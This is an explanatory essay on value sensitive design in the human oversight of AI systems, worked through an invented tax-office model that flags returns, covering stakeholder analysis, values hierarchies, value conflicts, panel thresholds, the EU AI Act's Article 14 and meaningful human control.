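# Value sensitive design in the oversight of AI systems

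## What value sensitive design is and what overseeing an AI system involves

Value sensitive design is an approach to designing technology that accounts for human values throughout the design process. Its practitioners ask whom a system will affect and what those people care about, early enough that the answers can still change what gets built. Researchers developed the approach in the 1990s, mainly for information technology, and others have since tried it on wastewater treatment and wind parks. A person overseeing an AI system watches what it does and steps in when it goes wrong. The people who design the overseer's work make choices about values, whether or not they think of them that way. They decide what appears on the overseer's screen, how long the overseer has for each case, whether the overseer can stop the system or only report a problem, and which harms to look for.

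### Origins and basic terms

Friedman and Hendry (2019), in *Value Sensitive Design*, trace the approach to a 1992 paper by Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn on human agency and responsible computing. Friedman and Kahn analysed agency in people and in machines, drew out the consequences for moral action and for the technical features of computer systems, and called for empirical work on people's moral psychology. The name came later, in a 1996 article by Friedman in the magazine *Interactions*. In 1999 Friedman and Kahn joined Alan Borning at the University of Washington, where they set up the Value Sensitive Design Lab. The approach has dealt with artificial intelligence from the beginning, as Friedman and Hendry list the 1992 paper among the early projects on AI and autonomous agents.

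In this literature, a value is whatever people find important in their lives, with an emphasis on ethical and moral concerns. The lab's web page, *About VSD*, gives the same definition. In 1997 Friedman limited the term to matters of human welfare and justice, which excluded, for example, a preference for tea over soda. *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems*, by Friedman, Kahn and Borning, widened it to whatever a person or group considers important in life, and its examples included morning tea, friendship and clean air. The current definition moves partway back towards ethics. Friedman and colleagues also list thirteen values that system design often touches, as a prompt for designers, and warn that the list is incomplete. It includes privacy, freedom from bias (the absence of systematic unfairness to individuals or groups) and accountability (the ability to trace an action to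 the person or institution behind it).

Designers in the 1990s mostly spoke of "users", but value sensitive design uses the term "stakeholders" to include people who never touch the system. A direct stakeholder is a person or organisation that interacts with the system or its output. An indirect stakeholder is someone who is affected by the system but never or rarely uses it. In a medical records system, the doctors, nurses and insurers are direct stakeholders and the patients are indirect ones, and Friedman and colleagues complain that designers have often paid too little attention to the patients' privacy. The terms describe roles, so one person can be both. Friedman and Hendry give the example of a police officer who drives a patrol car with a video camera. She is a direct stakeholder on duty and an indirect one when a colleague's camera happens to film her on an evening walk.

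There is no obvious place to stop counting indirect stakeholders. Friedman and colleagues admit that for some designs, a designer could probably claim every human being as one. Their rule of thumb is to prioritize people whom the system affects strongly and large groups whom it affects somewhat, which still leaves much to the designer's judgement.

Value sensitive design uses three kinds of investigation, which designers can do in any order and usually repeat. In conceptual investigations, they work out what the relevant values mean, who the stakeholders are and how to handle conflicts between values. In empirical investigations, they study the people concerned through interviews, surveys, observation or experiments, and test how well a design serves them. In technical investigations, they examine the technology to find which features help or hinder a value, and to build better ones.

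A project on web browser cookies, the small files by which a website recognises a returning visitor, shows how the three inform one another. According to Friedman and colleagues, the team first analysed the idea of informed consent and arrived at five criteria, among them that users learn about likely harms and benefits and can clearly refuse. It then assessed two browsers, Netscape Navigator and Internet Explorer, against those criteria over five years of development. In both 1995 and 1999, a newly installed browser accepted every cookie without notifying the user. The team then redesigned a browser, and trials during that work led it to add a criterion missing from the original analysis, minimal distraction. People who face too many requests for consent may grow numb to them and start to accept or refuse by rote. An official who has to confirm hundreds of machine decisions a day faces much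 the same risk.

Friedman and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of empirical work is limited because facts do not entail values. A survey can show what people consider important, and a designer who ignores it is guessing, but the survey cannot show that those people are right.

### What a designer can settle in advance

Friedman and colleagues hold that a technology's effects depend on both its design and its users, a position they call interactional. A technology's features make some uses easy and others hard, and its users' goals shape what they do with it. This position rejects both the idea that designers fix a technology's values once and for all and the idea that social forces alone decide what it does. A screwdriver, for example, is made for screws and can also serve as a poker or a pry bar, but it is useless as a ladle. An online calendar that displays everyone's appointments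 in detail helps an organisation hold its staff to account and makes it difficult for them to keep anything private.

The same goes for the tools of oversight. People can't override a system unless its designer gives them a way to, such as a button on a screen, but adding the button doesn't ensure that they will press it. Friedman and Hendry name norms, practices and incentives as major influences on what a technology does, and a designer seldom controls these. This is why value sensitive design keeps returning to empirical study after the first version exists. It is also a reason to be wary of claims that a system protects a value because its designers intended it to.

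### A tax office and its two layers

A tax office might use a model to score each return and flag some for officers, who review them and decide whether to open an inquiry. This example is invented but close to existing practice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012, last revised 2023), computer systems in a number of countries do much of the work of issuing decisions on tax returns, which has narrowed tax inspectors' discretion. Responsibility has shifted towards the managers and computer experts who turn the law into algorithms.

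The officers in this example are direct stakeholders. The taxpayers are indirect stakeholders because they never see the model, but it can lead to an inquiry into them. Friedman and colleagues discuss a similar case from the usability researcher Jakob Nielsen, who imagined a system that looks for fraud among applicants for unemployment benefit by asking them many personal questions and checking the answers for inconsistencies. Such a system could be very easy to use, but people could still find it unacceptable because it intrudes on their privacy.

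*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as work that people do deliberately to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgement, established criteria or the law calls for it. Because oversight must be deliberate, an officer who happens to notice some odd flags from the tax office's model is not overseeing it unless the office has given the officer that job and trained them for it. Under this definition, oversight is effective to the extent that harms become rarer and less severe, so the office cannot show that its oversight works just by showing that it has appointed an officer.

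The framework grew out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. It separates a task layer, where the AI system and the people who use it do the job, from an oversight layer, where people watch over that job and correct it. Each layer has its own task, people, technology and organisation. For the tax office they might look like this:

| | Task layer | Oversight layer |
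|---|---|---|
| Task | Find returns that understate the tax due | Catch wrong or unfair flags and limit the harm they do |
| Technology | The model that scores and flags returns | Logs, alerts and summaries of flag rates |
| People | Officers who decide whether to open an inquiry | The same officers when they overrule a flag; an analyst; a compliance officer |
| Organisation | Tax law, deadlines, case targets | Time for review, authority to overrule, a channel for reporting problems |

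The officers appear on both sides because Gaube and colleagues, like Friedman and Hendry, classify people by role. An officer works in the task layer when using a flag to pick a case, and in the oversight layer when rejecting a bad flag. This double role is convenient for the office but may be awkward for the officers, since their case targets may reward accepting flags quickly.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight further into at least three kinds. In real-time oversight, people follow individual outputs and can halt, change or override them before they do harm, as the officer does when reviewing a flagged return. In systemic oversight, people look at many cases together, which leads to changes in the system or in the work around it. An analyst at the tax office might find that the model has become less accurate since the tax rules changed, and have it retrained. In compliance oversight,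 people enforce legal and contractual obligations. A compliance officer might read taxpayers' complaints and order a correction.

An office that has only the first kind will miss things, however diligent its officers are. Suppose the model flags self-employed immigrants twice as often as other people with similar returns. Each flag may look reasonable, and the pattern appears only when someone counts the flags. Suppose the model also misses a common form of evasion. The officers never see the returns it doesn't flag, so they have nothing to overrule. According to Gaube and colleagues, successful monitoring first requires that information be available; overseers must then notice the relevant signs and interpret them correctly. To intervene, overseers also need the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an available action that would help. Overseers who lack the authority are held responsible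 for harm they had no power to prevent.

The framework is conceptual work by a large group of specialists, who also turned it into a template and filled that in for four cases: hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, they found a risk that responsibility would get lost between two designated overseers, so the template can help people find gaps on paper. Finding out whether an organisation that follows it prevents more harm than one that does not would take experiments and field studies.

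### AI overseers, constraints and goals

The overseers described so far are all human. An AI overseer is a model that checks the outputs or conduct of another AI system against written rules. The tax office could have one read the reasons that accompany each flag and hold back any flag based on a taxpayer's nationality. Gaube and colleagues would not count this as oversight by itself, because they define oversight as a human activity. It would fall under oversight technology, an optional aid to the people in charge, like the automatic warnings they mention for out-of-bounds measurements.

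A designer has to give a human overseer time, training, authority and information that a person can take in, whereas an AI overseer needs written rules. An experienced officer can judge what is fair without ever spelling out the standard. Once the office gives the check to a model, the people who draft its rules have to settle on a wording, which may bring into the open a dispute about values that had been left vague.

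Such rules can treat a value as a goal or as an ethical constraint. A large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh a goal, but the system may not cross an ethical constraint, whatever it would gain. The tax office has the goals of recovering unpaid tax and sparing honest taxpayers needless inquiries, and it will trade some of one for the other every time it adjusts the threshold for a flag. A ban on flagging people for their nationality would be a constraint, so no amount of recovered tax would justify an exception. Friedman and colleagues describe a similarly structured notification service for office teams, whose designer made a worker's wish for privacy override colleagues' wish to know what that worker is doing.

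They also use "constraint" more loosely when they advise designers to treat conflicts between values as constraints on the design space and to look for a design that respects both sides. That advice concerns how a system is designed, whereas an ethical constraint binds the finished system while it runs.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, as Gaube and colleagues summarise it, will soon require people to oversee high-risk AI systems to reduce the risks that technical safeguards cannot remove. People cannot oversee a system unless they can follow what it is doing and step in, so designers have to build in ways to do both.

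The obligations for the high-risk uses in Annex III, one of the Act's two routes into the high-risk category, were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on 27 July 2026. It postponed the date for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. The remaining high-risk systems, which fall under product-safety law, follow in August 2028. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, an account of the political deal behind the change, the obligations were delayed so that the standards and support measures that clarify the rules would be in place first.

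As of December 2026, Article 14 does not yet apply, and designers of Annex III systems have about a year to prepare. Lawyers would need to judge whether a model like the tax office's counts as high-risk, but the design problem is the same either way.

### Two questions

If the tax office identifies its stakeholders, interviews taxpayers as well as officers, writes down its constraints and gives its overseers time and authority, will the resulting oversight protect the chosen values? Or will the officer still confirm whatever the model outputs, despite the office's good intentions?

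The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry observes that designers can base a machine's model of ethics on the tradition they prefer, whether Kantian ethics, which centres on duty, utilitarianism, which adds up welfare, or the Confucian or African Ubuntu tradition. Value sensitive design also starts from particular preferences. Friedman and Hendry acknowledge that an early version of its list of values was rooted in moral theories based on duties and on consequences. A taxpayer who reasons from neither kind of theory may still come under scrutiny.

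## What the method requires of designers, step by step

Suppose the tax office follows value sensitive design when it plans how officers will review flagged returns. It can take its instructions from two places. Friedman and colleagues close *Value Sensitive Design and Information Systems* with practical suggestions for designers. Friedman, Hendry and Borning (2017), in *A Survey of Value Sensitive Design Methods*, updated those suggestions and described fourteen methods for carrying them out. Taken together, they ask designers to:

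1. state which values the project supports and where the designers themselves stand;
2. identify the stakeholders and justify who is in and who is out;
3. list the benefits and harms for each group;
4. map those benefits and harms to values;
5. write a working definition of each value;
6. look for conflicts between the values;
7. design something, test it, and return to whichever earlier step the test has thrown into doubt.

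Designers don't have to take the steps in exactly that order. In the survey, Friedman and colleagues warn that "no simple algorithm or checklist will suffice", and they let designers start from whichever value, technology, policy or setting is most central to their work. The cookie team started from informed consent. The tax office would start from a technology, since it already has the model. Advice on when to do fieldwork also varies. In Northeastern University's teaching materials, fieldwork comes first, whereas Friedman and colleagues suggest listing stakeholders at the desk and then correcting the list in the field.

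### Separating the designers' values from the project's

Designers bring their own values to the work and can build them in without noticing. The survey's remedy is value source analysis, in which the team keeps three lists. Project values are the ones the team has agreed to support, often through a public process or on a funder's terms, and they also serve as criteria for judging the result. Designer values are the personal and professional commitments of the people doing the work. Stakeholder values are what the groups involved in or affected by the project care about. A designer need not build in every value she holds, and the lists let her see when she is building one in.

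The standard example is UrbanSim, a simulation that forecasts how a city region will develop over twenty years or more under different policies. Borning, Friedman and Kahn, in *Designing for Human Values in an Urban Simulation System*, say it is meant to help citizens and local governments make better-informed decisions about transport and land use. People fight over those decisions because some want walkable neighbourhoods, while others want affordable housing, room for businesses to expand or less government. The team adopted fairness (in the sense of freedom from bias), accountability and democracy as project values. It also decided that the simulation should not favour or rule out any stakeholder's values in advance.

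UrbanSim's designers leaned towards protecting the environment. According to Friedman and colleagues, this was in tension with the project's value of representativeness, which called for treating environmental values even-handedly alongside others such as economic development. The team therefore scheduled periodic design reviews to make sure the project's values received due attention. This is good evidence that a team can notice its own leaning and plan for it. But Friedman and colleagues don't report what the reviews found, so it is not yet evidence that reviews correct the leaning.

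Even-handedness also affected the code. Modelling walking takes a finer spatial grid than modelling car traffic, and a simulation without walking would have favoured driving, whatever its designers believed. According to Friedman and colleagues, the team also offered many indicators, such as the acres of rural land converted to urban use each year, so that people could judge a forecast by what mattered to them.

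At the tax office, the three lists might differ a good deal. The project's values, set by law, are equal treatment and the collection of tax due. The data scientists may value accuracy, partly because they know how to measure it. Officers may want discretion, and taxpayers may want the office to leave them alone unless it has a good reason not to. If accuracy then appears in the specification as the overriding aim, the team can check who put it there.

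Designers should also disclose their backgrounds. Friedman and colleagues quote a team that worked in Rwanda with recorded interviews about the genocide tribunal. The team members stated their professions, their countries, and their independence from the Rwandan government and the United Nations.

### Who is in and who is out

Defending a list of stakeholders is harder than making one. Designers must "legitimate" each group they include, in the survey's term, by giving an analytic or empirical reason for it, and the reasons for leaving a group out can matter just as much. Friedman and colleagues recommend writing down as many indirect groups as possible before cutting any, because the important ones may not be obvious. Researchers working on a phone app for bus passengers, for instance, found that the drivers were key indirect stakeholders. The tax office might list accountants, spouses who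 file jointly, the employees of a small firm under inquiry, and people who depend on tax-funded services.

Listing people as stakeholders does little for them if they can't speak freely. Low-level employees may have no say over a system they use every day, so Friedman and colleagues ask designers to make it as safe as possible for them to raise concerns. For example, a junior officer who thinks the model is unfair shouldn't have to say so in front of the manager who sets the case targets. If age or health keeps people from taking part, other members of their group or advocates should speak for them.

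The method offers no firm test of who counts as a stakeholder. In *Thought Experiments for Conceptual Work*, Ajmani, Houtti and colleagues (2026) imagine a system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, which judges use in sentencing. If the system overpredicts, more people go to prison, and the owner of a for-profit prison gains. Because the system affects the owner, the owner is a stakeholder whose perspective designers should value. Ajmani and colleagues think most people would object to that conclusion. They infer that this definition of a stakeholder is too broad, since it doesn't separate moral claims from financial ones.

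A defender can reply that designers must give a reason for including anyone, and that profiting from errors is a reason for exclusion. This rules out the prison owner, but it leaves the reasons to the designers' discretion, which Ajmani and colleagues also complain about. It may work better to screen interests than people. At the tax office, for example, a taxpayer who evades tax has an interest in a model that misses evasion, which nobody needs to honour. The same person also has an interest in keeping medical receipts away from curious officers, and that claim looks as good as anyone's.

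### From harms to values

For each group that remains, the team lists the benefits and harms the system may bring. This can change a project. Friedman and colleagues describe a study of office screens that showed live video of the plaza outside, in place of a window. The researchers hoped the screens would improve workers' health, mood and creativity. When they considered who else the screens affected, they noticed the people crossing the plaza, whose images appeared indoors without their knowledge. They surveyed 750 of these passers-by and interviewed 30, and more women than men voiced concern about privacy.

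Designers work back from the harms and benefits to the values they affect. This step can be trivial, as when an invasion of privacy harms privacy, but one effect can also affect several values. For example, a needless tax inquiry harms a taxpayer's welfare because it costs them money and makes them lose sleep, and it also harms accountability if nobody will say who decided to open it.

Designers can check their results against the list of thirteen values. Nine are rooted in moral theories of duties and consequences: human welfare, ownership and property, privacy, freedom from bias, universal usability (everyone can use the technology successfully), trust, autonomy (people can decide, plan and act in pursuit of their goals), informed consent, and accountability. Friedman and colleagues chose the other four because they are relevant to system design: courtesy, identity (people's understanding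 of who they are over time), calmness, and environmental sustainability.

The thirteen values overlap, and the list omits many others, including kindness, loyalty and humour. In the later survey, Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the risk that people will misuse such a list to entrench some values over others that matter equally. Whether these thirteen belong on the list is a separate philosophical dispute.

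### Asking people

Designers need the people concerned to correct this kind of desk work. Six of the survey's fourteen methods are mainly for representing or eliciting values, and the rest are for other steps.

| Method | What designers do |
|---|---|
| Direct and indirect stakeholder analysis | Identify whom the technology may affect and how, and justify the choice |
| Value source analysis | Keep project, designer and stakeholder values apart |
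| Co-evolution of technology and social structure | Design policies and working practices together with the technology |
| Value scenario | Write, or have others write, stories that bring out wide, indirect and long-term effects |
| Value sketch | Have people draw how they understand a technology or a place |
| Value-oriented semi-structured interview | Ask whether a feature is all right or not all right, and why |
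| Scalable information dimensions | Vary the scale of something, such as how precisely a record gives a location, to see where people's comfort ends |
| Value-oriented coding manual | Sort answers into defined categories with sample responses |
| Value-oriented mock-up, prototype or field deployment | Put a rough or working version in front of people |
| Ethnographically informed inquiry | Spend a long time with a community and its technology |
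| Model for informed consent online | Check a design against criteria for informed consent |
| Value dams and flows | Drop options that even a few people strongly reject, then favour those that many like |
| Value sensitive action-reflection model | Interrupt a co-design session with prompts that make people reconsider |
| Envisioning Cards | Use a deck of 32 cards to raise questions about stakeholders, time, values and widespread use |

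The number of methods has kept growing. Van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, counts seventeen in Friedman and Hendry's 2019 book, which added stakeholder tokens and two methods for projects that outlast a human lifetime.

The simplest tool may be the question "Why?". In the survey's example, older people reject a home video system that would let their families check on them. Asked why, one might say that her family can know she has visitors but not who they are. Asked again, she might say she has a new friend and it's none of their business. Her answers give designers a fairly exact requirement instead of a flat refusal. Friedman and colleagues also advise asking about a value indirectly, through a concrete situation, because people often can't explain the concepts they reason with.

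People's answers can upset a designer's assumptions. Researchers interested in phones as a safety tool asked homeless young people to write short stories about how a phone could keep someone like them safe. One wrote about using a phone to record police harassment. Another wrote that phones don't keep people safe, because someone who calls the police about a crime might get beaten up later for snitching.

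A stated value may be a bad one. Van de Poel gives the example of people who think it important to treat others differently because of their race or gender. He wants designers to examine with stakeholders whether there are good reasons for a stated value, and to stay open to values no one mentioned.

### Definitions, and how testing changes them

A working definition should be a few sentences long, because designers can't work from a book-length one. Small differences in wording lead to different products, as Van de Poel shows for privacy in a health app. If privacy means secrecy, the app should collect as little as possible and delete it after a while. If privacy means control, the app needs a screen where users decide who sees what and a database that records their choices. Under a third definition, information should follow the norms of its setting, so a doctor may see what an employer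 may not. Designers who adopt this definition have to establish those norms before building them in.

A team may also learn from testing that its definition was incomplete, as the cookie team did. That team had drawn its five criteria from the literature on research ethics. "Informed" meant disclosure and comprehension, and "consent" meant voluntariness, competence and agreement. Its redesigned browser, a version of Mozilla, listed each cookie in a sidebar as it arrived, red for those from third parties and green for the rest. Clicking an entry opened a tool for managing that cookie. According to Friedman and colleagues, early versions supported informed consent but reduced usability, and needed more work.

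The trials added a sixth criterion, minimal distraction, which changed what the team meant by informed consent. Without it, a browser could have formally met the other five criteria while its users clicked yes without reading. The 2017 survey's model of informed consent includes this change by requiring that asking for consent not put an undue burden on people. A tax office that defined review as "an officer sees every flag" might similarly find, in its first month, that officers see the flags without examining them.

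### The values hierarchy

Programmers need more than a well-defined value to know what to build. The philosopher Ibo van de Poel proposed the values hierarchy in 2013 to provide the missing steps. Designers first translate a value into norms, which state what respecting the value means in a given setting, and then translate each norm into requirements specific enough to check. The Delft Design for Values Institute's *From Vague Social / Ethical Values to Concrete Design Requirements* (2018) recounts his best-known example, in which the value is animal welfare in a henhouse. One norm is that hens have enough living space. The requirements under it include at least 450 square centimetres of floor per hen and a height of 40 centimetres over at least 65% of the area.

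Here is an invented hierarchy for the tax office, starting from freedom from bias.

| Norm | Applies to | Requirement | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Select nobody for their nationality | Model | Take no nationality, birthplace or name as input | Constraint |
| | Officer's screen | Hide nationality until the officer has decided | Constraint |
| Expose honest taxpayers in every group to the same risk of a flag | Model | Keep the gap in risk between groups small, and never above two percentage points | Goal, with a constraint at two points |
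| | Officer's screen | Show the reasons for a flag before the score, and make rejecting it as quick as accepting it | Goal |
| Let taxpayers get errors put right | Appeal route | Give each appeal to an officer who had no part in the first decision | Constraint |
| | Appeal route | Settle most appeals within 30 days | Goal |

The last column shows which requirements the office may trade off. If money runs short, managers may let appeals take 40 days, but they may not send them back to the officer who made the mistake. IoF2020's *How do we integrate these values in our solution?*, a guide to putting the hierarchy into practice, notes that norms can be commands or prohibitions. This distinction helps to identify constraints but isn't enough on its own, since the rule about who hears an appeal is a command and the office still treats it as a constraint. The team has to decide the status of each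 requirement and write it down.

The IoF2020 guide also stresses that the links between the levels aren't deductive. Removing nationality from the inputs doesn't guarantee that the model ignores it, since the model may infer it from an address or a transfer abroad. The word "bias" can also refer to more than one norm. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 self-employed taxpayers understate their tax, and 50 of 1,000 employees do. The model flags four-fifths of the understated returns and a tenth of the honest ones in both groups. Honest taxpayers then have the same 10% risk of being flagged in either group. But 80 of the 240 flags among the self-employed are wrong (33%), compared with 95 of 135 among employees (70%). The model is unbiased if fairness means that honest people face equal risk, but biased if it means that officers can rely equally on flags in both groups.

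This supports a criticism in the Delft Design for Values Institute's account, which proposes adding a fourth level to the hierarchy, between value and norm, where designers record which conception of the value they have chosen. In the tax office's table, this level would reveal the most contestable decision, which is now hidden, and let critics see where to object. Van de Poel suggested using hierarchies to map disagreement, since two stakeholders can compare theirs to find out whether they differ over the meaning of a value, over a norm or only over a number.

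*An ecology of participation for fusion energy development* (2026) describes the same steps in current use and warns that designers may be unable to translate some values into features. Courtesy towards taxpayers might be one of these, because the office can specify the wording of a letter but can hardly specify the tone of a phone call.

### When values conflict

A stricter limit on wrong flags usually means catching less evasion. Van de Poel distinguishes four ways to handle a clash between values. Designers can optimise, putting both values on a common scale and looking for the best total. They can satisfice, setting a minimum for each value and accepting any design that meets every minimum, as the two-point limit does. They can respecify a value, looking for another adequate reading of it that conflicts less with the other value. Or they can innovate by finding a design that avoids the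 clash. Lighter cars, for example, use less fuel but leave less room for airbags, and an engineer might look for a lighter airbag before deciding how much safety to give up.

Optimising requires someone to weight the values. Researchers increasingly recommend the "best worst method" for ranking conflicting values, according to *An ecology of participation for fusion energy development*. The method relies on expert opinion, and some researchers worry that it misrepresents individual users' preferences.

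New rules may resolve a conflict that new software can't. In the survey's example, employees at a large software company worried that asking or answering questions in a shared knowledge base could hurt their reputations. The designers combined technical features, such as anonymous posts, with management policies on whether contributions would count in annual performance reviews. The tax office could likewise redesign the officer's screen and the case targets together. Northeastern University's materials treat a draft policy as a prototype that designers can test with stakeholders, as they would software.

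### Dams, flows and a panel of 40

Miller, Friedman and Jancke presented the value dams and flows method in 2007, based on work at the same software company. Designers first remove every option that even a small percentage of stakeholders strongly object to. These objections are the dams. Designers then favour the remaining options that a good percentage of stakeholders find appealing, which are the flows. Giving strong objections priority is plausible, since a feature that a few people can't live with may do more harm than a popular one does good. Researchers later used the method with heart patients to choose among ways of securing implanted devices, and one of the mock-ups was a tattoo of the device's password.

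The thresholds are rules of thumb. Friedman and colleagues put the cut-off for a dam at about 7–10% in research so far, and call the right figure an open question. They give no number for flows. Van de Poel describes a flow as something that most if not all stakeholders want, which sounds much stricter than "a good percentage".

Suppose the tax office convenes a panel of 20 officers, 12 managers and 8 taxpayers. The panel considers a review design in which an officer confirms a flag with one click and the taxpayer learns of the flag only when the inquiry opens. Six of the taxpayers strongly reject the design, and nobody else objects. Six out of 40 is 15%, so a 10% threshold would rule the design out, but a 25% threshold would not.

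At a 25% threshold it takes ten people to make a dam, and the panel has only eight taxpayers, so they couldn't stop any design without help from the staff, even if they all objected. Changing the makeup of the panel has the same kind of effect as changing the threshold. If three-quarters of taxpayers object, a panel of 40 with 20 taxpayers yields 15 objections, or 37.5%, and the design is rejected at both the 10% and 25% thresholds. With only four taxpayers there are three objections, or 7.5%, and the design survives at both. Taxpayers' opinion is the same in each case, so the people who choose the panel and the threshold largely determine the result.

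A low threshold protects small groups, but it also lets a few officers block a design. At 10%, any four officers can remove a design that records how often each officer accepts a flag without reading it, even if all eight taxpayers want it.

*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) formally analyzes rules that accept every option approved by at least a fixed share of voters. The right share depends on the application, so 90% may suit one setting and 40% another. These rules satisfy anonymity, which means the result can't depend on who cast which vote. A dam works the same way if not strongly objecting counts as approval. Anonymity is fair in an election, but on the tax panel it gives six objections from the people who face the inquiries the same weight as six from managers who don't.

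The office could give up anonymity and add a rule that a design is dropped if at least half of any one group strongly rejects it. Six of the eight taxpayers, or 75%, strongly rejected the one-click design, so it would be dropped whatever the overall threshold. Somebody would then have to define the groups and decide whether self-employed immigrants count as a separate group or as taxpayers. Eight people are also too few for a precise percentage. Even if the office had drawn them at random, a 95% confidence interval for the share of all taxpayers who object would run from roughly 35% to 97%.

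Whatever the threshold, the panel is also limited to judging designs that the office has already drawn up. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (2023) reports that critics call this "pseudo-participation", because people who only choose among ready-made options have no influence over the agenda. Perhaps the taxpayers would prefer a phone call before the inquiry, but the office will learn this only if it asks them before drawing up the options.

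### An auditable version

A team can take all of these steps and leave little record of them. The engineering standard IEEE 7000-2021 sets out similar duties as a process that an outsider can check. Work on it began in 2016 and drew on ideas from *Ethical IT Innovation*, by the information systems scholar Sarah Spiekermann. The international standards bodies adopted it in 2022 as ISO/IEC/IEEE 24748-7000. Practitioners call the approach based on the standard value-based engineering.

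The method has three stages. The organisation first describes the planned system, its setting and its stakeholders, and asks how much control it will have over its outside partners. It then explores the values at stake, groups the expected effects under them and ranks the groups. Finally, it derives "ethical value requirements", which may be technical or organisational, and uses risk analysis to turn them into system requirements. Higher-risk systems need a more detailed assessment. Along the way, the organisation keeps a register of values and publishes a statement of its ethical policy. An auditor at the tax office could trace a requirement in the specification, such as the one to hide nationality, back to the value it serves.

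The process is more prescriptive than value sensitive design about where values come from. Teams have to look at the system from several moral perspectives in turn: its harms and benefits, its effects on people's character, the duties it affects and the traditions of the local culture. In *Eliciting Values for Technology Design with Moral Philosophy*, Bednar and Spiekermann (2022) found that different ethical theories lead people to see different things in the same technology, and they argue for using more than one.

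Value-based engineering also requires senior managers to endorse the ethical principles personally, and the organisation must be willing to abandon a system whose ethical problems it can't solve. The values hierarchy has no provision for abandoning a system. When Van de Poel presented the henhouse example in a lecture, someone asked whether a designer who cared about animal welfare should be designing battery cages at all. He agreed that the question was morally important but said that his approach didn't cover it.

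The City of Vienna announced in 2024 that it would apply value-based engineering to its online portal for residents and seek at least one certification. Such a certificate is evidence that an organisation followed the process. The tax office could earn one while its officers kept confirming every flag, because the auditor reads the register of values but doesn't observe the officers at work.

### Systems already in use

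All of these procedures work mainly from values to requirements, and critics object that this neglects how people use a system once they have it. Pozzi and Tacq (2024), in *From design intentions to critical practice*, add that many systems have no clear starting point at which anyone could have built values in. Their example is software that scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Its inputs can include a criminal record or a history of sexual assault, and a doctor may trust the score over a patient who truthfully denies misuse. Because the software grew out of older record-keeping systems, there was no first design meeting at which someone could have raised these problems.

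The objection succeeds against anyone who goes down the chain once and stops. It is less damaging to the method as written, which calls for testing and repetition. Designers can also work through the values hierarchy in reverse, starting from an existing feature and asking what purpose it serves. If the officer's screen shows a countdown clock, the answer might be faster case handling, a value that nobody had written down. Van de Poel answers with the interactional position, which holds that design influences how people use a technology but does not determine it. He asks for monitoring after launch because a technology's effects often become clear only then. For instance, products that use less energy are cheaper to run, so people may run them more and cancel the saving. When the office retrains a model, even requirements that were already met need to be checked again.

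De Reuver and colleagues proposed in 2020 that designers add a fourth kind of investigation, reflexivity, in which they ask whether a system in use still serves its intended values or has raised new ones. They assign this monitoring to the company that provides the platform. Pozzi and Tacq find this of little help where the provider doesn't do it, and look to the people the system affects. They point to Turkopticon, a tool for workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site that pays people for very small tasks. Outsiders built it to display workers' reviews inside the site's own interface, so that other workers could decide which tasks to accept. Taxpayers can't add a comparable tool to the tax office's system, so the appeal route is more important than its place at the bottom of the table suggests.

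Critics have a stronger case against how the method has been used than against its texts. Van de Poel writes that most work has gone into the early phases, such as eliciting values and handling conflicts. He finds few good examples of projects that addressed several values from start to finish and were then systematically evaluated. He also thinks there are no good methods yet for validating that a finished design embeds the values its makers intended. He therefore prefers the term "design for privacy" to "privacy by design", which suggests that the design alone will deliver privacy.

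## Human control as a design value, and what machine learning changes

In the one-click design that the tax office presented to its panel, an officer must click before any flag leads to an inquiry, but few people would say that she controls what happens to the taxpayer. If designers could say what control requires beyond her click, they could put control at the top of a values hierarchy like any other value, with norms and requirements beneath it.

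The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own once launched. Many governments, campaigners and scholars agreed that people should keep such control over lethal force, but they had no detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) proposed one in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. Following value sensitive design, they wrote it as a set of design requirements, which they also meant to cover civilian systems such as self-driving cars.

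Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. The theory holds that people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in trouble on the street may know that he should help and still be unable to leave the house, so the process behind his behavior doesn't respond to reasons well enough. A brainwashed person's actions come from a process that isn't her own. The theory allows human decisions to have ordinary causes. If responsibility depended on a special, uncaused power of choice, people might lose it whenever they delegated a decision to a machine. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the process through which people act, and they turn Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions into tracking and tracing.

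### Tracking

A system meets the tracking condition if it demonstrably responds to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances. The system here includes the operators and their screens as well as the software. The software's behaviour has to vary with those reasons, much as the mercury level in a thermometer varies with the temperature, but the software doesn't have to understand them.

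The term "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven explain with a tennis match. You see Roger Federer serve for the Wimbledon title, switch off the television and conclude that he has won. But rain has stopped play, and the broadcaster is showing last year's final. Federer then wins this year's too. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but you would have believed the same thing if he had lost. A method tracks the facts only if it gives the right answer now and would also do so if the facts were different.

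An image classifier can fail in the same way. One model seemed very good at telling wolves from huskies, until researchers found that it relied on the snow behind most of the wolves and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

The tax office could test whether its system relies on irrelevant features by giving it pairs of invented returns that differ in one respect. If one taxpayer declares 8,000 euros less than her employer reported and the other declares the full amount, the system should flag only the first return. If the returns differ only in home address, the system should give both the same result. The system must also adapt when people's reasons change. Once the law permits a deduction that it used to forbid, the system should stop flagging that deduction.

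Designers can improve tracking without changing the software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a self-driving car that can't deal safely with cyclists could stay under human control if planners gave it a separate lane. Likewise, if the model handles returns with foreign income badly, the tax office could send them all straight to officers.

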